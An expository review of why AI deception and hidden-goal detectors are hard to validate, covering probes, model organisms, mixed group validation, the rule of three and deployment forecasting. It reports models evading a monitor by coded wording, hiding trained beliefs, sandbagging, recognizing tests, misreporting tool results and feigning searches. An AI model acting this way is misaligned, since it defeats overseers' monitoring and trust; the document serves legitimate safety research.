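Suppose an auditor runs a detector on 200 ordinary models and it flags ten. If all 200 are harmless, the false positive rate is 5%. But nobody knows that they are harmless, which is why the auditor wants a detector. If eight of the models are dangerous and the detector caught seven of them, it flagged three of the 192 harmless models, and the false positive rate is about 1.6%. Assuming that ordinary models are harmless therefore overstates a detector's false positive rate, provided the detector flags a larger share of dangerous models than of harmless ones.

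The assumption does more damage when the auditor also uses it to set the alarm threshold. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary models trigger an alarm, but a tenth of all ordinary models share a dangerous trait. Even if every alarm is correct, the detector can flag at most one in ten of the dangerous models.

Testing a detector on harmless models provides no information about its sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches. A detector that catches 95% of dangerous models and one that catches none could produce identical results on harmless ones. Statisticians call sensitivity unidentifiable in this case because different values fit the data equally well, so testing more harmless models will not help estimate it.

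Following up a detector's alarms does not solve the problem either, because it does not show how many cases the detector missed. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives an invented example of 82 patients who each have two scans for lung cancer. Doctors biopsy the 61 patients with at least one positive scan, but not the 21 with two negative ones. The biopsies show how many positive scans were right, but not how many cancers both scans missed, so the doctors cannot calculate the sensitivity of either scan. Similarly, a company that investigates only the conversations its monitor flags cannot calculate the monitor's sensitivity. An auditor looking for hidden goals is worse off, because there is no equivalent of a biopsy to settle whether a flagged model has one.

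### What it takes to call a model deceptive

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To test a detector, researchers need transcripts that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest by this definition. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such transcripts.

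Calling a model "deceptive" is a claim about what it believes and what it wants. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behavior. Someone who knows two of an agent's beliefs, goals and actions can often infer the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety and mates, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and a plain conversation provides only words, not actions, to infer them from. A man who says that a safe is empty and then tries to rob it shows by his actions that he lied, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, an observer can't tell which statement it believes.

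The label also depends on why the model misleads. Strategic deception means misleading someone because of what they will believe, as a poker player does when bluffing. A stick insect that fools predators with the shape of its body doesn't meet this definition, nor does an opossum that plays dead by instinct. Neither does a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays, because whining has worked before. Telling a bluff from a habit takes experiments. If the owner is visibly sceptical and the dog keeps whining the same way, that suggests a habit. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by changing its prompt and checking whether its behavior changes with what the other party seems to believe.

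Smith and colleagues show how hard this can be with a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarized each application, and another made the decision from the summary. The training rewarded favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants from disfavored countries in more critical language. It may have planned to conceal the information or acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they would want to investigate further before labelling the transcripts.

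Role play is a second obstacle, because a model that says something false in character is not lying to the user. MASK, a widely used test of honesty under pressure, includes a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards documents beneath the White House and is hiding an incident there. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied that it was, which would count as dishonest under MASK. But the model also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a scene in a novel.

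Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether such prompts were realistic, and three rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of whoever wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions themselves may have made the models more likely to judge the prompts artificial.

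Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it kept calling itself Qwen under ordinary questioning. A test that compared this answer with Gemini's usual one would count it as a lie. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and after a MASK prompt, an instruction to stop role playing almost always got it to identify itself correctly. Smith and colleagues conclude that simply telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, its answer was false but honest, and a detector would be correct not to flag it.

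### Ways around the missing labels

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient alone.

- **Detecting known falsehoods instead of deception.** Researchers can get models to say false things much more easily than they can get them to deceive strategically. They still have to establish that the model believes otherwise, and decide whether a line spoken in a role counts.
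- **Taking labels from the chain of thought**, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is clear. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it cannot separate a detector of deception from a detector of written plans. The most sophisticated deception known in late 2025 relied on written reasoning, and Smith and colleagues expected that later models might manage without it.
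- **Training a belief or a lie into a model.** Training acts directly on what a model does and may or may not change what it believes. Researchers then have to check the belief by the same uncertain methods as before, and checking is harder if they have also trained the model to hide it.
- **Studying misbehavior that arises without prompting**, such as cheating on programming tasks. Agents take actions that can contradict their words, which helps. But each case has more possible explanations, and the models of 2025 may never have deceived strategically in natural settings.
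- **Training on simple deception and hoping the detector also works on complex deception.** It might. Without complex cases nobody can find out, and a company would want evidence before it paused a product because of an alarm.

How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, separates two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector can give auditors useful leads. This only requires the detector to respond to something that tends to accompany misbehavior, without proof of what the model believes. The stronger hope is that a detector can support confident statements about a model's beliefs, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. Smith and colleagues' objections apply mainly to the stronger hope, which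 is also the one that matters for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because Bayes' rule can't be applied to a lead whose reliability is unknown.

### Models told to lie

The easiest substitute for a deceptive model to create is an ordinary model instructed to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical setup, in which a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user then asks whether a statement is true. An answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The detector receives the question and the answer but not the instruction.

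Many such detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. To build this probe, researchers give the model the same factual sentence twice, once after telling it to act as an honest person and once after telling it to act as a deceptive one. They cut the sentence off before it becomes true or false ("The blue whale is the..."), so that the probe has to learn the difference in apparent intent rather than in content.

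On a set of games that instructed the model to lie about itself, this probe had an AUC of 0.984, close to perfect. On sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), its AUC was 0.518, about the same as guessing. On a part of MASK that concerns facts the model knows, its AUC was 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. The 0.984 may also overstate how well the probe detects lies, because the games inspired Smith and colleagues' Qwen experiment, in which the model may have believed what it was saying.

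The wording of the two instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of training facts accounted for less than 3%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each of ten test sets raised the average AUC from 0.69 to 0.80, but they made that choice after seeing the results. A single probe chosen beforehand averaged 0.72.

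They also trained probes on examples from each test set, and these probes had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Someone with labelled examples of a kind of deception can apparently build an excellent detector for it, but nobody has labelled examples of the kind that might lead to a catastrophe.

A good score on models told to lie shows that a detector can recognize the effects of that instruction. Those effects may come more from playing a part than from deceiving anyone. According to Natarajan and colleagues, earlier tests found that these probes often flag harmless fiction and role play.

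### Models trained to hide a trait

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known bad trait so they can test detectors on it. Because the trait is in the model rather than the prompt, it resembles a hidden goal more closely than an instructed lie does.

Cooney and colleagues tested the same detectors on both kinds of case. The Apollo probe is the type Natarajan and colleagues used. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no when answering 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives the median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is guessing) and the AUC.

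| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUC, told to lie | AUC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. If the false positive rate stayed at 1% in the tests, the Apollo probe caught about 71% of the instructed lies and 5% of the trained ones. Testing it only on instructed lies would have overestimated its sensitivity to trained lies by a factor of 14. The probe missed so many trained lies partly because a threshold chosen on ordinary chat was wrong for the models that told them. It still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75.

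The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also prompted models, without training them, to hide what they believed about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on these models too, so they probably cannot detect this type of lie, whether it comes from training or prompting. But the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on them, which suggests that training weakened it.

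An AI judge that read the models' chains of thought did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had removed every transcript in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which favored a detector that reads the reasoning. They had good reason to remove these transcripts, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it or might produce the words by reflex, and in neither case would it be lying. They surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said.

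Their own model organisms are more convincing. One model's reasoning identifies the user as female, and it uses feminine endings when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but it denies any knowledge of the user's gender when asked. On new kinds of task, the gender models built from one base model acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those built from a newer one did so in 78%. Cooney and colleagues point out that the method is still circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first detect the lie in some other way, so their test set can contain only lies that somebody already knows how to detect and leaves out those that would be hardest to catch.

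The way researchers put a trait into a model also affects how easily auditors find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of a model one of 14 hidden traits, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Some versions learned their trait from documents that described it and others from sample conversations that displayed it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess its trait. An AI agent investigated each version with various tools and made ten guesses about the trait, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

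Averaged across the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same traits, but the easiest had learned them from documents, while the hardest had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The best tool found 87% of the traits in the easiest group. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on one training method can create false confidence, since nobody knows which method best resembles a future dangerous model. Their success rates also overestimate sensitivity, because the agent knew there was a trait to find and had ten guesses. Every model had a trait, so the rates don't measure false alarms.

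A detector may respond to the training that produced a trait and not to the trait itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms before and after finetuning, on the first few words of unrelated web text. The differences alone showed what the training had been about. When the researchers amplified the differences in a model that had learned false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with baking instructions. An AI investigator with access to the differences was more than 30 times better at identifying the details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

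These traces probably come from training a model on a large amount of text about one subject. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them, though it sometimes left the model with a weaker version of the trait. A model that acquired a dangerous goal gradually, over ordinary training on all kinds of text, might have no such trace. A detector that relied on the trace would then do well on every model organism and miss the real case. Researchers can check for this by training control models the same way on a harmless trait. If the detector also flags the controls, it is detecting signs of the training method rather than the dangerous goal.

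### Staged scenarios

In a staged scenario, researchers put the model in a situation where lying would be useful and see what it does, without telling it or training it to lie. In one scenario used in several studies of deception, the model plays a trading bot and receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. This tests a detector on lies the model chose to tell, which neither of the other substitutes does. But the model is still playing a character, and it may not believe there is a boss to deceive.

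Many tests only describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model would behave. In their example, a model is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in that situation would have to find the news in an email, among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy, and work out for itself what the news meant and what actions it could take.

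Psychologists would not trust an extraversion questionnaire unless people who scored high also behaved in an extraverted way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young find that researchers rarely establish that an AI model's answers match its behavior, though they describe their own evidence of a mismatch as preliminary. They examine tests of the models themselves, but the same problem affects any detector whose test cases come from models' answers. A model may also recognize that it is being tested.

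More realistic scenarios would reduce these problems but make the labels less certain. A wrong answer is easy to label as a lie when the model was instructed to lie. But if an agent leaves something out of a report after hours of work on a real computer system, it may have hidden the information, forgotten it or thought it unimportant.

### Mixed group validation

Psychologists have a similar difficulty with tests for faking. Some people who claim compensation for a brain injury do badly on memory tests on purpose, and they seldom admit it. So researchers often test their methods on volunteers asked to fake, just as AI researchers use models told to lie. *A Bayesian approach to mixed group validation of performance validity tests* (Mossman, Miller and colleagues, 2015) estimated the accuracy of one widely used test without assuming that volunteers behave like real fakers. It built on a method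 that Robyn Dawes and Paul Meehl proposed in 1966.

Mixed group validation uses two groups that each contain some true cases. Researchers have to know what share of each group is affected, but not which members. In any group, the share with a positive sign is made up of true and false positives. Writing P for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and F for the false positive rate:

Share with the sign = P × Se + (1 − P) × F

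One group gives one equation with two unknowns, Se and F. A second group with a different base rate gives another equation, and the two equations have a single solution.

Suppose a sign appears in 50% of a group that is 60% affected, and in 26% of a group that is 20% affected. The groups differ by 24 percentage points in how often the sign appears and by 40 points in how many members are affected. The gap between the sensitivity (Se) and the false positive rate (F) is therefore 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60, or 60 points. In the second group, the 26% with the sign equals F plus 20% of that gap. Since 20% of the gap is 12 points, F is 14% and Se is 74%.

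This method doesn't require anyone to identify a true case, but the answer depends on the base rates. If the first group is really 50% affected, the gap becomes 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 80 points, which gives a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. A ten-point error in one base rate would then make a sign with a likelihood ratio of 9 appear to have a ratio of about 5. Occasionally such an error produces an impossible result. If the researchers had put the first group at 45%, they would have calculated a sensitivity of 103%.

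The method also needs more data than ordinary validation. With 200 people in each group, chance alone could put the estimated sensitivity anywhere from about 59% to 89%, compared with about 68% to 80% for 200 confirmed cases. The method also assumes that the sign has the same error rates in both groups, which may be false if cases in the more affected group are more severe. In *Considerations Underlying the Use of Mixed Group Validation* (2013), Jewsbury and Bowden regard the method as promising because it needs no perfect standard of diagnosis. Their later paper, *A Description of Mixed Group Validation* (2014), examines how violated assumptions and inaccurate base rates affect it.

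The method cannot be used when the base rates are unknown, as *Man vs ModelofMan* notes about clinical judgement. Psychologists can often get an approximate base rate from earlier studies that used a slower or more expensive diagnosis. No such diagnosis exists for dangerous AI models, and estimates of their base rate vary at least a hundredfold. Even good estimates would not help much if the base rates were low. If 2% of one group of models and 1% of another were dangerous, an error of one percentage point in either group's measured flag rate would change the estimated difference between Se and F by 100 percentage points.

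A single group of models known to be safe lets an auditor estimate a detector's false positive rate, but not its sensitivity. Suppose everyone agrees that a set of old models is too weak to be dangerous, so its base rate is zero. The detector flags 5% of them, which gives the false positive rate. It then flags 14% of a set of new models. Its sensitivity is 95% if 10% of the new models are dangerous, 50% if 20% are, and 20% if 60% are. All three combinations fit the data exactly. To choose between them, the auditor would need a group with a known base rate above zero, and no such group exists.

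If harmless new models set off the detector no more often than old ones do, at least 9% of the new models would still have to be dangerous, because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. That assumption is doubtful, since new models differ from old ones in many harmless ways. If the detector had flagged 5% of both sets, the auditor would have learned even less, because that result could mean either that none of the new models is dangerous or that the detector cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

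Auditors could create a group with a known base rate by mixing model organisms with ordinary models. But the calculation would then give the detector's sensitivity to model organisms, which they could have measured directly.

### Using several tests at once

Meehl's *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion* addresses a harder version of the problem, in which researchers suspect that their cases fall into two kinds but have no reliable way to sort them. Statisticians now often use latent class models for this, which infer the hidden groups from how several tests' results agree and disagree. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* applies one to Chagas disease, a parasitic infection.

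*Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification*, a genetics paper, explains why at least three tests are necessary. Two tests have five unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each, and the base rate. Their results can combine in four ways, but the shares of the four combinations must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers. Three tests have seven unknowns and provide seven independent numbers, which is just enough. An auditor with three detectors could therefore, in principle, estimate each one's sensitivity without a confirmed case or a known base rate.

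The calculation assumes that the tests err independently, which the genetics paper describes as impossible to check but usually justifiable in practice. The assumption is hard to justify for AI detectors because AI judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose no model is dangerous, but some harmless quirk makes all three detectors flag the same 5% of models. The calculation would then give a base rate of 5% and perfect accuracy for all three detectors, even though every alarm was false.

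## What tests and deployment records without a catastrophe can show

A developer who cannot validate a detector can still cite a record of many conversations, or many models, without a catastrophe. Such a record sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of ending in a catastrophe and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the largest value they would accept solves:

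(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is close to 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. For fewer than about 30 trials, the approximation is poor and the exact equation is better.

The table applies the rule to three units of prediction. The number of conversations is how many OpenAI researchers analyzed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT. The four-year period begins with ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

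| Record without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound | What a rate that high would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million conversations | 2.3 in a million | About 2,300 cases a day at a billion conversations a day |
| 50 models | 5.8% per model | An even chance of a catastrophe among the next 12 models |
| 4 years | 53% per year | A catastrophe about every other year |

These are upper bounds, not estimates, so the true rate could be zero in every row. Few people would put it near 53% a year, but four years without a catastrophe are too few to show that it is much lower, so anyone who believes that must have other reasons.

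The rule also assumes that reviewers would have noticed any failure. If they catch only half of the harmful conversations, the bound doubles to about 4,600 a day. If nobody knows what share they catch, the rule gives no bound, so unknown sensitivity is a problem for clean records too.

### How much testing would be enough

Engineers faced this problem when they began to use software to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the most frequently quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of an airliner's operation. They did not think this excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

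Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, worked out how long it would take to test a life-critical system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. One failure would still give a very uncertain estimate. By the rule of three, the 10,000 copies would have to run three times as long, about 340 years, without a failure to show that the failure rate is this low.

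Engineers could instead fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because the common ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

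Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone should believe after a clean test. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for a further t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without failure, is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to end up expecting a million failure-free hours must expect about a million at the start. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, the equivalent formula gives a chance of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that it will succeed again. After 50 models without a catastrophe, the chance that the next model causes one would be 1 in 52, or about 2%.

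Someone who thinks catastrophes are very unlikely will reject that figure, because the formula starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. The record cannot settle the disagreement. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 500 per year and another at 1 in 20. Four years without a catastrophe are only 1.2 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. It would take about 60 years without a catastrophe for that ratio to reach 20.

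AI companies can collect a billion conversations in a day, an advantage that aircraft engineers lack. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were then about matters such as whether the test environment was realistic and whether the program that judged the results was reliable. They added that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence, and denied having set the fixed numerical limit that some readers had assumed. A billion AI conversations with no failures found could support a claim of a very low failure rate per conversation, but only if a trustworthy judge had checked them all.

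### Trials that do not count separately

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and there may be far fewer of these than recorded runs. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times on each of 1,000 scenarios and sees no failure. If the runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million. But if the model always fails in certain scenarios and never in others, repeating a scenario adds no information. The developer then has only 1,000 trials, and up to three in 1,000 scenarios could be dangerous. Similarly, 50 models that share training methods may amount to only a few independent trials.

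Conditions also have to stay the same for a record without failures to predict future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini write that an attempt to fix a program can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. They add that nobody knew how to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. AI developers go further and replace the whole model, and users keep finding new uses for each one.

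Abilities matter even more, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whatever its goals are. If only five of the 50 models could have caused one, the upper bound for models that capable is 45% rather than 5.8%.

A model's inability to cause a catastrophe can itself be a good argument for safety. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system seldom fails from evidence that it has no relevant fault. The second kind does not depend on counting trials. If a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, it will not do so however many conversations it has. Confidence comes from tests of what the model can do, and those tests have to be repeated for each more capable model.

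### Models that recognize tests

A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety if a model behaves better in tests than in use. By 2026, leading models could usually tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations and between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of standard tests. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, measures both how well a model recognizes tests and how recognizable a given test is.

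A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 27% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating at tasks, and 0.018% of real conversations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, but warns that they give only a lower bound on how often models notice a test, because a model can notice without writing so.

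Evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in staged scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 study in which the same kind of change had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. These results may be compatible because, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another study found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can have one without the other.

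Even the possibility that a model can tell it is being tested makes safety results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses training by OpenAI that made models act covertly less often but also made them more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

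The rule of three can greatly understate a model's possible failure rate if the model recognizes when it is being tested. If a model passes 10,000 tests, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.03%. But if it recognizes 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the bound rises to 3%. If it recognizes all of them, there is no bound. Tests for catastrophic behavior may be the easiest to recognize, since a real opportunity to seize control of a data center is rare and a staged one is hard to make convincing.

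### Records that only survivors can keep

Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so the historical record would contain no human extinction however high the risk had been. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about how much it weakens our survival as evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose that half of 1,000 inhabited planets face a 2% risk of extinction every year and the other half face none. After a century, about 66 of the 500 risky planets still have inhabitants, as do all 500 safe ones. In this case a clean record is good evidence of safety, because survivors who knew these numbers could lower their estimated chance of living on a risky planet from 50% to 12%.

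Now suppose that all the planets face the same risk, and nobody knows whether it is 2% or zero. There will probably be survivors either way, and all of them will have a clean record. Some philosophers conclude that the survivors learn nothing from this record, because they could not have observed anything else. Others reply that it is still evidence, because any particular person was less likely to be alive if the risk was 2%.

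This dispute concerns only outcomes that leave no witnesses. The ordinary rule still applies to a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, or one in which people lost control of AI but survived, because it would appear in the record. For AI, the dispute has made little practical difference so far, because four years without a catastrophe are too few to exclude a yearly risk of 50% even under the ordinary rule.

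### Forecasting rare behavior from near misses

The rule of three treats all harmless answers alike, although some came much closer to being harmful than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference. A model that receives the same dangerous request many times may refuse almost always and comply occasionally. The paper defines the request's elicitation probability as the chance that the model complies. Researchers can often calculate it without waiting for a harmful answer, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a particular harmful sentence gives the probability of that sentence.

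Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more dangerous requests than a small test did. To forecast how dangerous they will be, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(1 ÷ n) = a × Q(n) + b

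Here Q(n) is the score that one request in n reaches or exceeds, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast for a larger deployment. The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The theory shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous of 100 test requests succeeds one time in 10⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. Among 100,000 requests, the most dangerous would then succeed about one time in 60, a far higher rate than any seen in the test.

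Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the elicitation probability of the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, was off by a factor of about 250. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

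Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions. They varied the instructions that gave the model its role, such as health assistant, and forecast the highest probability the model would give to the bad choice under any instructions. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors were higher, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behavior elsewhere.

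The forecasts covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues kept the deployments small enough to check the forecasts, and think the method would extend further. They did not test a forecast from 1,000 test requests to a billion conversations, a million times as many. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, so the results do not show how accurate the forecasts would be if users changed their requests.

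This method works for behaviors that every request has some small chance of producing. A model that would try to escape control only when it had a real opportunity might have no measurable chance of misbehaving on any test request. The ten highest scores would then reflect more ordinary failures, and extending the line would not help estimate the chance of an escape attempt.

### Replaying real conversations

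OpenAI's approach uses real conversations instead of artificial requests. Williams and colleagues take ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share containing each kind is the forecast for the new model. Models have difficulty distinguishing these replayed conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

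In the main trial, Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts were therefore a fair test of accuracy, though the final ones came too late to inform the release. The table shows five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

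| Behavior | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

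OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 models studied. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in the last row of the table, where the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

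Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They did better in categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and were closer in eight of those 11. For prohibited content, across three releases, they correctly predicted the direction of changes this large in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests. This is useful because developers care most about changes, but the number of cases is small.

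Simulations that use old conversations cannot measure very rare behavior. OpenAI puts the lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that rate could still occur nearly 5,000 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happened once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues say that such risks need other methods, and that old conversations may not elicit failures that depend on a new model's new abilities.

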